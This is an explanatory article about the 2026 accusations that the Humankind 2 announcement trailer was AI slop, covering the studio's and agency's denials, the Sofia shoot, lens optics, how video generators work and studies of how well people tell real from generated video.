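# The dispute over whether the Humankind 2 trailer was AI slop

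## What happened to the Humankind 2 trailer?

*Humankind 2* is a historical strategy game for PC by the Paris studio Amplitude, which plans to release it in 2027. The studio first showed its announcement trailer on 25 August 2026, at the Gamescom games fair. Most of the trailer is a short film of births in different periods of history, each seen through the newborn's eyes. Many viewers thought the film was made with generative AI and called it "AI slop". Amplitude replied the same day that a crew had shot it with actors on sets in Sofia, Bulgaria. About a week later its advertising agency, BETC, said the film contained no generative AI, and on 4 September Amplitude published footage of the shoot.

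### The game, the fair and the terms

According to Amplitude's description on Steam, the online shop that will sell the game, the player leads a people from its earliest settlements into the modern age, founding cities, commanding armies and adopting a new culture in each era while a changing climate alters the map. Players call the genre 4X, for explore, expand, exploit and exterminate, and its best-known series is *Civilization*. The first *Humankind* came out in 2021, when Amplitude belonged to the Japanese publisher Sega. The studio regained its independence in 2024, according to its *Why Early Access?*.

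Gamescom takes place every August in Cologne. On the evening before the halls open, its organisers stream Opening Night Live, a show in which publishers present trailers for upcoming games. Output Lag's *Humankind II announced by Amplitude Studios for 2027 on Steam* (2026) places the trailer in the pre-show. Japanese sites give the date as 26 August because it was already past midnight in Japan.

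Generative AI is software trained on existing works to produce new images, video, sound or text from a prompt or an example. "AI slop" is a derogatory term for poor, mass-produced AI content, though people also use it for anything that merely looks AI-made. Live action is camera footage of real people and objects. Computer-generated imagery, or CGI, is older than generative AI and need not involve it. Artists build a digital model of something like a tornado or a spaceship, animate it, and use software to calculate how light would fall on it.

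Compositing joins separately made images into one shot. For example, a crew may film an actor in front of a blue screen. Software then removes the blue, and an artist adds a digital sea and adjusts the colour and light until the two appear to belong together. Most big-budget trailers mix live action and CGI in this way. Saying that a trailer "is AI" can therefore mean either that someone generated the whole film from a prompt, or that a crew filmed the actors and a generator supplied part of what surrounds them. Amplitude's first reply to its accusers addressed only the first possibility.

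### Nine births

The fullest description of the film comes from BETC's press release, carried by the advertising trade site The Stable. The film begins with a birth in prehistory (the Neolithic, by the agency's account), followed by births in ancient Egypt, among the Maya, on a Viking ship in a storm, in feudal China, in London during the Black Death, in a settlers' wagon in the American West, in France during the Second World War and, in the near future, on a spacecraft orbiting the Earth. The camera shows each birth from the child's point of view, so parents, midwives and strangers lean in and look straight into the lens. BETC wanted to show the parents' joy alongside whatever threatened people in that age, such as weather, plague or war. *BETC Paris Stages 9 Births From Different Eras to Hype 'Humankind 2'*, an interview with the two directors in the advertising magazine Muse by Clios,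 remarks on how many umbilical cords are cut in the film, and on a moment when a Maya figure with a blade looks ominous until the viewer realises what the blade is for.

The trailer fits nine scenes into a minute and a half or less, leaving eight to eleven seconds for each, and even attentive viewers misread some of them. Output Lag's list of scenes, published on the day of the show, included a hunter in furs roaring at the camera, a crowd with torches, a street of timber-framed houses and a woman in a bonnet in "a ship's cabin", which is presumably the settlers' wagon. A writer at Gizmodo later mistook the Maya city for Tenochtitlan, which was Aztec. Output Lag also called the sequence "live-action-styled", which doesn't make clear whether anyone had filmed it.

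The film closes with the title line "Humankind is about to begin again", and the trailer then cuts to pictures from the game: a snowy coast with icebergs, an archipelago with a classical city, and a desert with pyramids. The music is an arrangement of Isaac Albéniz's "Asturias". The mother in the spacecraft is the heroine of the first game's campaign, probably Lucy Adams. In shots, *Hail Lucy Adams, first of SEGA's name* describes Adams as the lead of BETC's earlier *Humankind* trailer, a Neanderthal who goes on to conquer Rome and invent rock and roll. A hired director, Romain Chassaing, made the earlier trailer. Two of BETC's creative directors, Benjamin Le Breton and Arnaud Assouline, wrote and directed the new film themselves, for the first time in their careers.

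### The accusations and the first reply

Accusations that the trailer was AI-generated began almost immediately. Zwiezen (2026), writing for the games site Kotaku in *The AI Panic Is Forcing Developers To Prove Their Trailers Were Made*, recalls that some people thought AI had generated the whole trailer, while others thought it had generated parts of it. Gizmodo described an immediate chorus of accusations, but neither Zwiezen nor Gizmodo says how many people made them.

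Amplitude responded on X on the evening of the premiere. It called the trailer "live-action" and said the crew had filmed it at Nu Boyana Film Studios in Sofia with "real actors, practical sets, and custom-made props created specifically for the production". (Practical sets are physically present in front of the camera.) It also promised to share behind-the-scenes pictures soon.

The post did not mention AI, CGI or post-production, although a trailer showing a storm at sea and a space station plainly used a lot of the last two. Several outlets nevertheless read the post as a full denial. Creative Bloq's *The Humankind 2 trailer looks so much like AI* reported as fact, based only on the post, that the trailer was not made with AI. GamesRadar+'s *Humankind 2 devs respond to "AI slop" accusations*, published on 26 August, understood the studio to have confirmed that the trailer contained no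 generative AI, and was inclined to believe this, partly because the game's Steam page carried no AI notice.

TweakTown's *Developers of Humankind II respond to accusations of AI-generated Gamescom 2026 trailer*, from the same day, was more careful on this point. It said flatly that the trailer was not AI-generated and called such accusations baseless, but noted that Amplitude had not made clear whether it used generative AI in post-production. The two statements are consistent only if "AI-generated" means generated entirely by AI. TweakTown also reported that the studio had confirmed "blue-screen compositing", but those words are not in the post on X, and it is unclear where the site found them. The technique would be unremarkable in a film of this kind.

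Viewers were also split, according to Creative Bloq, between people sure they had spotted AI artefacts (small errors that generators leave behind) and people who saw deliberately stylised camerawork. Under the studio's post, GamesRadar+ found one person who liked the premise and hoped the explanation was true, and another who posted stills from the trailer and asked whether a camera had really taken them. One user on X accepted that the trailer had been filmed but still blamed the studio, arguing that AI clips of "historical figures doing a selfie" already existed, so a trailer built on that idea invited the accusation.

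Gizmodo's *The Fight Over Whether the 'Humankind 2' Trailer Is Slop*, which had appeared by 27 August, drew a wider point from the episode, arguing that "you know it when you see it" has become a dangerous standard for judging such work. It was also the most factually precise of the early reports. It noted that much of the picture had to be computer-generated, since a stormy ocean could not have been filmed in the Sofia studio, and that this was not wrong in itself. It also pointed out that Amplitude had not said that no AI was used, and it left open whether the trailer contained any generative AI.

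### The explicit denial

The release from BETC, the agency, was in circulation by 3 September and ends its account of the production with the sentence "It uses digital effects and CGI, but no generative artificial intelligence." *HUMANKIND II*, an entry in the advertising archive Ads of the World, has the same text word for word. This claim is much broader than the one Amplitude had made on X because it covers the whole film, including post-production. It also mentions the CGI, which Amplitude's statement had left out. The release closes with a remark by the two directors that a film about humankind "should be made by humans".

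The release reads like an ordinary campaign announcement and doesn't mention the accusations. The sentence about AI may have been in the draft before anyone complained, since agencies have begun to advertise the absence of generative AI as a selling point. But the release came out after a week of dispute, and by then the directors knew how viewers had reacted. In an interview with Muse by Clios, which had also come out by 3 September, they found it funny that people took the film for AI and demanded a making-of as proof. Asked why they had not used AI, they answered that a film about bodies and birth needed to feel organic, and that they had wanted real water, fire and faces around the camera. They acknowledged the effects work and added, "But everything we started with was real." That is an accurate description of a composited film, but it covers what the camera recorded more than what artists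 did to the recording afterwards. For the later work, readers have to rely on the release's flat "no".

On 4 September, ten days after the post on X, Amplitude released the behind-the-scenes material it had promised, as a video instead of stills. The data embedded with the video in *HUMANKIND 2 dévoile les coulisses de son trailer d'annonce* (Schmurz, 2026) give its length as 97 seconds, slightly longer than the trailer. Zwiezen reports that the video opens by explaining that it was made because of the many comments calling the trailer AI slop, and that Amplitude says no AI tools generated any part of the trailer. The broad denial now comes from the studio as well as its agency, although Zwiezen paraphrases it rather than quoting it.

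The press text released with the video seems to have been gentler. *Real Human Craftsmanship* (Allen, 2026) retells it as an answer to "player curiosity" about the trailer's look and never mentions AI. *Il trailer di Humankind 2 accusato di essere fatto con l'IA* (Tagliaferri) mentions the accusations, and its headline says the team shows the trailer to be all human, but the article reports no statement from Amplitude on generative AI. Such coverage gives plenty of detail about sets and costumes but leaves readers to infer Amplitude's position on AI.

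Most of the later coverage treated the dispute as settled. RIKUSYO (2026) ends *生成AI疑惑がかけられた『HUMANKIND 2』発表トレイラーのメイキング映像が公開！*, a report for a Japanese games site on 5 September, by calling the suspicion groundless. On 14 September, Rezende (2026), in *HUMANKIND 2*, presented the making-of to Brazilian readers as a "mega production" of history, real actors and CGI.

### The shoot in figures

BETC and Amplitude agree that the production took seven days of preparation and three of shooting, at a rate of three historical periods a day. The Bulgarian company B2Y ran the shoot for Prose on Pixels, the production arm of BETC's parent group. The directors told Muse by Clios that they looked at available sets while still writing the script and considered what each could become, which helps to explain how nine worlds could be ready in a week. They began with the Second World War scene, which had some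 actors inches from the lens, others firing rifles in the background, and an explosion. The crew shot the whole film with a wide-angle lens at very close range, so costumes, make-up and props had to look convincing up close. Amplitude employs a full-time historian on its games, and the directors say they wanted the same care over period detail in the film.

On several details the two companies' accounts differ.

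| | BETC's release | Amplitude's making-of material |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of the film | 95 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Actors | no figure | 25 |
| Extras | nearly 100 | more than 100 |
| Crew | no figure | about 150 |
| Effects company | Light VFX | LiveFX |

The head counts in the right-hand column come from RIKUSYO, who also lists a pig, five chickens and several dozen mice. Allen also mentions chickens, plus horses and a snake. The difference between ninety-odd extras and a hundred and five is unimportant, and both figures look like roundings of the same call sheet.

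The running time is odder, because Le Breton, who co-directed the film, put it at 73 seconds in a quotation that several outlets repeat, while the release from Le Breton's own agency lists 95. Gizmodo has 90, presumably rounded. Most likely, more than one cut exists, or one count leaves out material that the other includes. Output Lag describes the Gamescom trailer as going on to show the game after the last birth, so a count that stopped at the end of the live action would be shorter. Neither company has explained the difference in its published remarks on the film.

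Every outlet that worked from Amplitude's text calls the effects company LiveFX. BETC's credits call it Light VFX and list five of its staff, including the supervisor, Etienne Salançon, and the production manager. Light VFX is probably correct, because an agency is more likely than its client to know whom it hired, and a list of named staff is harder to get wrong than a name in running text. LiveFX is probably a slip that the press copied. The correct name matters a little more than usual here, because this is the company to ask about how the storm or the space station was made.

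### What the footage establishes and what it leaves to trust

Zwiezen describes the making-of as full of production footage showing real people, animals and sets. If the mothers, soldiers and chickens on screen were filmed in Sofia, then viewers who were certain of the crudest accusation, that the whole film was generated from a prompt, were wrong. The evidence for the shoot doesn't rest on Amplitude's word alone. Outsiders can also check the named studio, the local production company and the credits, which list a Bulgarian costume designer, production designer and make-up artist.

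Artists added weather, a tornado, a nuclear explosion and the scenes in space after the shoot, according to Allen, and Tagliaferri reports that the making-of explains the use of CGI for such things. Footage of actors on a set cannot show whether an artist spent several weeks rendering the sky behind them or a generator produced it in a minute. The public evidence that no one used a generator, for the sky or for any smaller repair to the image, is one sentence from BETC and Zwiezen's report of what Amplitude maintains. The companies are also the only source for the number of people and days involved.

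The two companies' statements are some evidence, because both were categorical when vaguer language would have served, and any of the artists in the credits could contradict them. The doubters quoted by GamesRadar+ and Creative Bloq pointed to stills from the trailer and its resemblance to AI clips they had seen.

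## Why did filmed footage look AI-generated?

Nobody surveyed the people who called the trailer AI slop, so the published explanations of their reaction are guesses, and some conflict. Gizmodo found the picture suspiciously sharp, while Zwiezen, at Kotaku, blamed its blurriness. A wide lens and a moving camera could explain both without any use of AI. But they don't explain why viewers who found the film strange suspected AI rather than an odd lens or low-budget effects. The most likely reason is that the film resembled a kind of AI-made history video that had been spreading online since 2025.

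### Faces close to a wide lens

Creative Bloq attributed much of the strangeness to what it described as a fisheye-style lens, which stretched faces and rooms towards the edges of the frame. In its own text on Ads of the World, the agency says only that the lens was wide-angle and often very close to the actors.

That combination distorts faces predictably. On a cinema sensor about 25 mm wide, a 14 mm lens takes in roughly 83 degrees horizontally, while a 50 mm lens takes in only 28. The camera therefore has to be much closer with the 14 mm lens for a face to fill the picture. An object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so moving closer exaggerates the nearest features. If a person's ears are 12 cm behind the tip of the nose, a camera 30 cm from the nose enlarges it by a factor of 1.4 relative to the ears (42 divided by 30). From two metres,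 the factor is 1.06, which is too small to notice. Faces near the edge of a wide picture stretch further, and a true fisheye lens also bends straight lines.

The lens explains the film's odd look well, but it is a weaker reason to suspect AI because lens distortion follows a fixed pattern. A face at the left edge stretches the same way every time, and a wall curves smoothly along its whole length. A generator's mistakes are less regular. According to Creative Bloq, some viewers cited the fisheye look as a reason to think a real camera was used.

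TweakTown also blamed the camera angle and the way people in every period look straight into the lens. Film actors usually avoid doing that, but here they could hardly avoid it because the camera shows the baby's point of view. Newsreaders and video bloggers look into the lens without being taken for AI, so eye contact alone can't have caused the suspicion, though it probably added to the unease. Zwiezen found the point-of-view shot "oddly stiff". The directors told Muse by Clios that they had to work out how high the camera should be, how close the actors should come and what a baby could see. Those restrictions left the camera less freedom than it would have on an ordinary set.

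In *Humankind 2 rozczarowuje AI?*, a report for the Polish site gram.pl, Berlik (2026) also named the perspective and the effects. Unlike the others, Berlik thought the style was unsettling on purpose. That fits the agency's account, in which each child arrives amid storm, disease or war. Some viewers may have felt the unease the directors intended and attributed it to AI.

### The running woman

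Gizmodo's analysis is the most detailed and the easiest to test. It concerns a shot from 0:35 to 0:40 in which a woman runs towards a retreating camera. Wherever the writer paused the video, the woman was in focus or very nearly so. Everything else in the middle of the frame was sharp too, while the edges had "some kind of motion blur effect". Gizmodo argued that this would be normal in a video game, where the virtual camera keeps everything in focus by default, but extremely difficult in a real market with real extras. It said that deep focus needs a lot of light and gets much harder when the camera moves.

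Whether that is right depends on the lens. A lens focuses perfectly at only one distance. A point of light nearer or further away lands on the sensor as a small disc, and viewers still see it as sharp so long as the disc is small enough. The range of distances that passes this test is the depth of field. It is at its most generous when the camera operator sets the focus to the hyperfocal distance, because everything from half that distance to infinity then looks sharp. The formula is

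H = f²/(N·c) + f

where H is the hyperfocal distance and f is the focal length of the lens. N is the aperture number, which is the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening, so a higher number means a smaller opening and less light. The last symbol, c, is the diameter of the largest disc that still looks like a point. For a cinema camera, 0.025 mm is a reasonable value. With all lengths in millimetres, a 14 mm lens at f/4 gives 196/(4 × 0.025) + 14 = 1,974 mm, or about two metres.

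| Lens and aperture | Focus set at | Sharp from there to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 mm at f/4 | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 14 mm at f/16 | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 50 mm at f/4 | 25 m | 12.5 m |
| 50 mm at f/16 | 6.3 m | 3.2 m |

BETC and Amplitude's published accounts of the shoot don't give the focal length or aperture, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the difficulty Gizmodo described arises mainly with longer lenses. With a 50 mm lens at f/4 focused on a runner three metres away, the sharp zone extends from about 2.7 to 3.4 metres. A focus puller, the crew member who adjusts the lens during a take, would have to keep the runner within that range, and the market behind would be blurred. With the 14 mm lens, the runner and the market both stay sharp without any refocusing, as long as they are more than a metre away. An aperture of f/4 is not especially small, and outdoors in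 daylight there would be plenty of light for it.

Gizmodo's point about light applies more strongly to the scenes it didn't discuss, where some actors were inches from the lens. If the same 14 mm lens at f/4 focuses on a face 30 cm away, only what lies between 26 and 35 cm away is sharp. Keeping both that face and a distant background sharp requires about f/16, which admits a sixteenth as much light. Alternatively, the crew can film the actor against a screen, and an artist can add a sharp background afterwards. The close-ups of parents and midwives are therefore more likely to look unnaturally sharp than the shot of the running woman.

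A wide lens should also produce a sharp centre and blurred edges in this shot, because the camera is moving straight backwards. Objects near the centre of the picture barely shift, while those near the edges slide inwards. An object's smear on the sensor is roughly r·d/Z long, where r is the object's distance from the centre of the picture, d is how far the camera travels while the shutter is open, and Z is the object's distance from the camera. An operator running backwards at three metres a second, with the usual shutter time of 1/48 second, covers about 6 cm during each exposure. A market stall a metre and a half away, 12 mm from the centre of the sensor, would smear by about half a millimetre, twenty times the limit for sharpness. The woman stays sharp because she and the camera move together.

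Zwiezen says the blurriness was a post-production effect. That could also be true, since artists often add motion blur to make digital elements match filmed ones. The trailer may well contain both blur from the camera and blur added later, which would be hard to tell apart from the finished picture alone.

### Digital surroundings, compression and small screens

Another explanation, from Gizmodo, was that the footage looked uncanny because it put real actors into entirely computer-generated surroundings. Compositing often does look wrong, because the light on the actor has to come from the same direction as the light in the added scenery, and the colour, grain, focus and blur all have to match. If any of these is slightly off, the actor seems pasted in, and viewers may sense this without knowing what is wrong.

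The trailer's digital weather, explosion and space scenes gave plenty of opportunities for imperfect compositing. Its credits list a head of computer graphics and a separate head of "2D", the department that normally does compositing. But Gizmodo wrote before the making-of video came out, and its word "entirely" was too strong. Zwiezen quotes the studio describing "multiple practical sets, each designed to represent a different era". Imperfect compositing is therefore a good explanation for the storm and the spacecraft, but a poor one for a face in a physical room.

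Video compression may have made the footage look worse, as Gizmodo suggested in passing, but it can't explain why this trailer stood out, because every other trailer at the show went through similar compression. YouTube and Steam compress video by storing an occasional complete frame and describing the frames in between largely by what has moved, all within a limited amount of data. Spray, smoke and a shaking camera change almost the whole picture at once. There isn't enough data to describe all those changes, so fine texture is lost first. Skin then looks waxy, which is also a common complaint about generated video. Gizmodo did not compare the stream with the original file, which would show how much damage the compression did.

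Zwiezen supposed that many people had watched on a phone, where details are harder to see. That is probably true, but a small screen hides a generator's errors as well as the pores and loose threads of real footage, so it makes viewers less reliable without making them favour either answer. Zwiezen also suggested that people were already nervous about AI, and other games at the same show did use it, which made viewers more likely to think the trailer was AI-generated.

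### How a generator makes a clip

*GRACE* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design of AI video generators, which has two parts. An autoencoder converts video into a much smaller grid of numbers and back again. A second neural network, a diffusion transformer, learns to produce new grids from random noise.

The autoencoder compresses video severely, typically shrinking a clip eightfold in width, eightfold in height and fourfold in time. Kim and colleagues work with clips of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels. The autoencoder keeps the first frame separate and merges the other 80 in fours, which leaves 21 steps in time, each a grid of 104 by 60 cells. The transformer then handles the cells in small groups, or tokens. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), the technical report on a fairly small generator from Motif Technologies, describes groups of two by two. With that grouping, the 81-frame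 clip becomes 32,760 tokens, most of which cover a patch 16 pixels square over four frames.

Training the transformer means spoiling such grids and having it learn to repair them. Engineers mix the grid of a real clip, z₀, with random noise, ε, according to

z_τ = (1 − τ)·z₀ + τ·ε

where τ is 0 for the clean clip and 1 for pure noise. Given the mixture, the value of τ and a written description of the clip, the transformer learns to predict ε − z₀, which is the direction leading from the clip towards the noise. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise and a user's prompt, asks for that direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Kim and colleagues used 50 steps in their comparisons. At the end the autoencoder's other half, the decoder, turns the finished grid into frames. There is no lens or scene anywhere in this process, so the focus in a generated clip obeys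 the optics above only as far as the network has picked them up from real footage.

Generated shots tend to be short, because the transformer compares every token with every other token at each step. Doubling the clip to 161 frames nearly doubles the tokens, to 63,960, and nearly quadruples the comparisons. The training clips are short too. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) used about 15 million clips, each a single shot of five or six seconds. The trailer also has short shots. Gizmodo's running woman is on screen for five seconds, a typical length for a generated shot, and Creative Bloq remarked that the trailer had the "short, sharp edits" of AI video. But quick editing is very weak evidence of AI, because advertisements were cut at this speed long before generators existed.

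Small and fast-moving things tend to go wrong in generated video. The face of a distant extra may occupy only one or two tokens, and, as Kim and colleagues note, the decoder cannot restore detail that never reached the grid. Stronger compression makes the loss worse unless each cell holds more numbers, which makes the transformer harder to train. Such failures were easy to see in the trailer for *ARK: Aquatica*, which does seem to have come from a generator. Windows Central's *ARK*, a March 2025 report on the game's announcement, describes fish that vanish and leave blurry trails, and people whose limbs bend unnaturally. Gizmodo, Kotaku and Creative Bloq name no comparable fault in the *Humankind 2* trailer. Creative Bloq mentions viewers who were convinced they had found AI artefacts, but doesn't describe what they had found. The commentators themselves mostly describe style. Generators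 have improved a great deal since early 2025, so a lack of obvious errors wouldn't rule out AI in a trailer made in 2026.

Gizmodo's complaint that AI video looks "too in-focus, too crisp" probably has something to do with the footage developers use to train their generators. *Conditional Residual Prediction* discards clips with visible blur or low aesthetic scores and starts each clip on a sharp frame. *VideoWeave* (2026) removes footage that is overexposed, badly composed or unsteady, or that lacks a clear main subject. *Adaptive Video Distillation* (2026) scores eight frames from each video for visual appeal and keeps the higher-scoring half of the videos. Its full title also lists oversaturation as a problem to fix in fast generators, which remove noise in only a few steps.

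The autoencoder can also clean up the picture. *Latent-Compressed Variational Autoencoder for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a test on clips with compression damage. The new autoencoder's output was closer to the undamaged originals than an older one's (40 against 53 on a scale where lower is better), and further from the damaged input clips. It had removed some of the damage without being instructed to.

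None of these papers tests whether viewers find the results too perfect. It is reasonable to infer that they do, since a network trained mostly on handsome, steady, well-lit shots will tend to produce more of them. The trailer partly matches this description, because the middle of the frame is crisp and there is usually one person to look at. Its violent camera movement and smeared edges match less well, since *VideoWeave*'s filter is meant to remove that kind of footage. All of this evidence also comes from research systems whose makers publish their methods. The generators whose output most viewers have seen are commercial ones such as Sora and Veo 3, and *Motif-Video 2B* notes that their training is largely undisclosed.

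### Too much history?

The directors told Muse by Clios that the level of detail in each era was perhaps part of what made people think of AI. They found this ironic, because they had built the sets partly to get that precision.

Taken literally, the theory is doubtful, because precise detail has been hard to generate. *Motif-Video 2B* reports that when training moved up to 720p, the videos followed the finer points of a written description less closely, because the prompt's words had to compete with a growing number of picture tokens. To a viewer able to check it, a correct Maya costume would, if anything, be evidence against AI. But few viewers can check one in the eight to eleven seconds that each scene lasts.

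A looser version of this explanation, that casual viewers noticed how much the footage contained, is more convincing. The trailer shows nine fully furnished worlds, with crowds and animals, in about a minute and a half, to advertise a strategy game. Building all that costs far more than describing it in a prompt, so someone who knew nothing about the shoot might well have guessed that it was AI-generated. But none of the viewers whose posts the press reproduced gave detail as a reason, and the explanation flatters the people who supplied the detail.

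### The AI history videos

From early 2025, short AI-generated videos set in the past spread on TikTok and other platforms. In one common format, a caption tells viewers that they have woken up in a place such as a medieval town during the plague, and the clip shows the room, the street and the staring townspeople in first person. In another, someone in period costume holds the camera at arm's length and chats to it like a travel blogger. The second format became much easier to make in May 2025, when Google introduced Veo 3, which generates speech along with the picture. Clips in both formats last only seconds and usually show famous periods, faces close to a wide lens and people looking straight at the viewer.

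The trailer has all of these features, and it also shows a plague. The user on X who blamed the studio, writing "you did kind of set yourself up there", was thinking of the selfie clips. The comparison is a little loose, since nobody in the trailer is holding the camera and the newborn doesn't speak.

Goldman (2026), in *Twórcy Humankind 2 posądzani o użycie AI w trailerze z Gamescomu*, an article for the Polish games magazine CD-Action, compared the trailer to a trend of AI-made clips from some time earlier that showed a series of births in different eras. The trend seemed to have died out, and Goldman found it strange that a studio would take it up now, when players were so hostile to AI. Goldman thought this was probably the first time that a trend begun by AI had crossed over into the "real world". The article doesn't name or link to any of the earlier clips, so it is hard to say how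 similar they were to the trailer or how many people had seen them.

The directors, however, told Muse by Clios that they had never come across a film that showed birth through the baby's eyes, so they had no reference to work from. The interviewer had asked whether the viewpoint made the film harder to frame and design, and no one mentioned AI clips. The directors traced the idea to the game, since players begin again in a world they have to learn, a sequel is a kind of rebirth, and the agency's trailer for the first *Humankind* had already taken one heroine through the ages.

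These accounts can all be true. The directors were describing what they had seen, and they could easily have missed a passing TikTok trend. Or they may have known the clips and thought their own treatment was different. Goldman's idea that the trend crossed over depends on the directors having borrowed it, and the only evidence for that is the likeness. Even if they borrowed nothing, a viewer who had scrolled past dozens of AI-generated plague towns had good reason to think of AI when they saw a filmed one shot from the same position.

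This explanation also has somewhat better support than the others, because a viewer on X gave it at the time of the reaction. Journalists proposed the lens, the focus, the compression and the phones as causes. Still, one post and one article are weak evidence of what a whole audience thought.

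## How well can people tell real video from generated video?

The trailer's likeness to AI-made history videos gave viewers a reason to suspect it, but they may not have been able to tell by looking. In six tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers showed people a mixture of real and generated clips and asked them which were which. People answered correctly between 55% and 66% of the time, when guessing would usually have been right about 50% of the time. They mistook between 23% and 42% of the real clips for AI-generated ones.

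### Hit rate and false-positive rate

Viewers can accept a generated clip as real or call a real clip generated, and two rates measure these mistakes separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of generated clips that viewers correctly call generated. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of real clips that they wrongly call generated. People who said the whole *Humankind 2* trailer came from a prompt made a false-positive error.

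Accuracy, the figure that studies usually give first, mixes the two:

accuracy = p·H + (1 − p)·(1 − F)

where p is the share of clips in the test that really are generated. Suppose two people each judge 50 generated clips and 50 real ones. Anna says "AI" to 45 of the generated clips and 30 of the real ones. Ben says it to 25 of the generated clips and 10 of the real ones. Both score 65%, but Anna has wrongly accused three times as many film-makers. A studio in Amplitude's position cares about F, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

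### A test with film and historical clips

The experiment closest in subject to the trailer is in *Synthetic Realities* (2025), a paper that Sarfraz, Karim and Kim presented at a design conference in Taipei that December. The experiment used 2025 generators, so its results describe somewhat older AI video than viewers had seen by August 2026.

Five designers made the generated clips in three ways. For text-to-video, they gave Google's Veo 3 a written description. For image-to-video, they used Lightricks' LTX Video to animate a still picture. For outpainting, they used Alibaba's Wan VACE to add generated imagery beyond the edges of real footage. They made several candidates each time and kept the best, which left 18 generated clips, six from each method, divided equally among film, history and natural environments. The 18 real clips covered the same themes and came from stock libraries and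 archives.

The 87 participants were aged 18 to 70, and none had worked professionally with AI, computer graphics or video production. Each judged all 36 clips, in random order and without sound. The clips lasted about 8 to 12 seconds, and participants could replay them as often as they liked before answering "real" or "AI-generated". Nobody told them how many clips were generated.

Participants were right 60% of the time overall. They recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips as generated, 49% of the outpainted ones and 43% of the text-to-video ones. They mistook 36% of the real clips for generated ones.

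How often participants recognised real clips as real depended heavily on the subject. They recognised only about 48% of the real nature clips. If the real clips were divided equally among the themes, like the generated ones, participants must have recognised about 72% of the film and history clips together and mistaken about 28% for generated video. These figures are probably the better comparison for a historical trailer, though they rest on only a dozen clips.

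The gap between the methods is harder to interpret because Sarfraz and colleagues used a different model for each. The text-to-video clips may have fooled people because of the method or because Veo 3 was the best of the three generators.

### Bigger and harder tests

A much larger study by Liang, Ma and colleagues, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, followed in August 2026. They collected real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, then gave the first frame of each clip and a description to nine generators. Twenty students reviewed the generated videos and the real footage, and could label each video "real", "generated" or "uncertain". The main analysis covers 17,850 videos with three judgments on each, or 53,550 judgments in all.

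They chose "generated" in 60.3% of judgments on generated videos and 22.8% of judgments on real ones. Another 5.3% of judgments on real videos were "uncertain".

About nine in ten of these videos were generated, so a reviewer who always answered "generated" would have been right about 90% of the time, compared with about 61% for the actual reviewers. But that reviewer would also have mislabeled every real video.

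Detection rates varied widely between generators. Reviewers recognized 75.8% of the videos from OmniWeaving, an open model, as generated, but only 45.1% of those from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, both commercial products. Two more reviewers then looked at the most convincing generated videos, and 633 were judged real by all five people who reviewed them.

Results varied even more between reviewers than between generators. One reviewer recognised 13.7% of the real videos as real and another recognised 93.3%, although all the reviewers had the same training on the labels and the interface.

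Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the task harder in *Reality Perception Gap*. They compressed each clip one to 20 times to imitate what happens when people repost a video. They also cropped some clips, changed the speed of others, and included real footage with optical faults such as hunting autofocus and coloured fringes. The 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists who took part judged 22 of the clips, 12 of them fake. Some of the fakes were real footage edited with AI, for example to change the lighting.

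The volunteers caught 44.5% of the fakes and called 33.1% of the real clips fake. Their accuracy was 54.7%, almost exactly what they would have scored by calling everything fake. The specialists did no better, catching only a third of the fakes, against 45.5% for the undergraduates. Their overall score implies that they called about a quarter of the real clips fake, fewer than the undergraduates did, so they seem to have been less willing to answer "AI" but no better at recognising it. With 13 specialists and ten real clips, that difference may be due to chance.

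Three other tests fall between these results. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Cambridge showed 40 people five-second clips with no identifiable people in them. Half of the clips were made with Veo 3.1. Accuracy was 66.4%. The reported errors imply a hit rate of 64% and a false-positive rate of 31%, but a caption in the paper swaps the two kinds of error, which would make the false-positive rate 36%.

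Xue, Qian and colleagues (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026) recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 silent clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones. Runway, which sells video generators, reported 56.1% and 58.0% in a test of its own Gen-4.5 model. Those figures are only a little lower than the academic ones, although Runway has an interest in showing that its product fools people.

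### Sensitivity and lean

Viewers may have a high false-positive rate because they say "AI" on slight evidence, or because they use a sensible threshold but can't tell real clips from generated ones. Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory, which assumes that each clip gives the viewer an impression of being more or less artificial. Impressions of real clips form one bell curve, impressions of generated clips form another, and the viewer says "AI" whenever an impression passes some threshold.

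Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

The function Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A viewer who can't tell the clips apart has a d′ of 0. For a viewer who doesn't favor either answer, a d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy in a balanced test, and a d′ of 2 gives 84%.

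The criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies:

c = −½·[Z(H) + Z(F)]

It is 0 when the viewer leans neither way, negative when the viewer leans towards "AI" and positive when the viewer leans towards "real".

In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, the three methods contributed equal numbers of clips, so the overall hit rate is the average of 79%, 49% and 43%, or 57%. Z(0.57) is 0.18 and Z(0.36) is −0.36, so d′ is about 0.5 and c about 0.09. For Liang and colleagues, Z(0.603) is 0.26 and Z(0.228) is −0.75, so d′ is about 1.0 and c about 0.24. This calculation counts "uncertain" answers as not saying "generated", but leaving them out changes d′ by less than 0.1.

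| | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Liang and colleagues | 60% | 23% | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Liu and colleagues | 45% | 33% | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Shi and colleagues | 64% | 31% | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Runway | 56% | 42% | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Xue and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each participant and published the averages. The other values come from pooled answers. Pooling tends to make d′ slightly too low when viewers use very different thresholds, as Liang's reviewers did.

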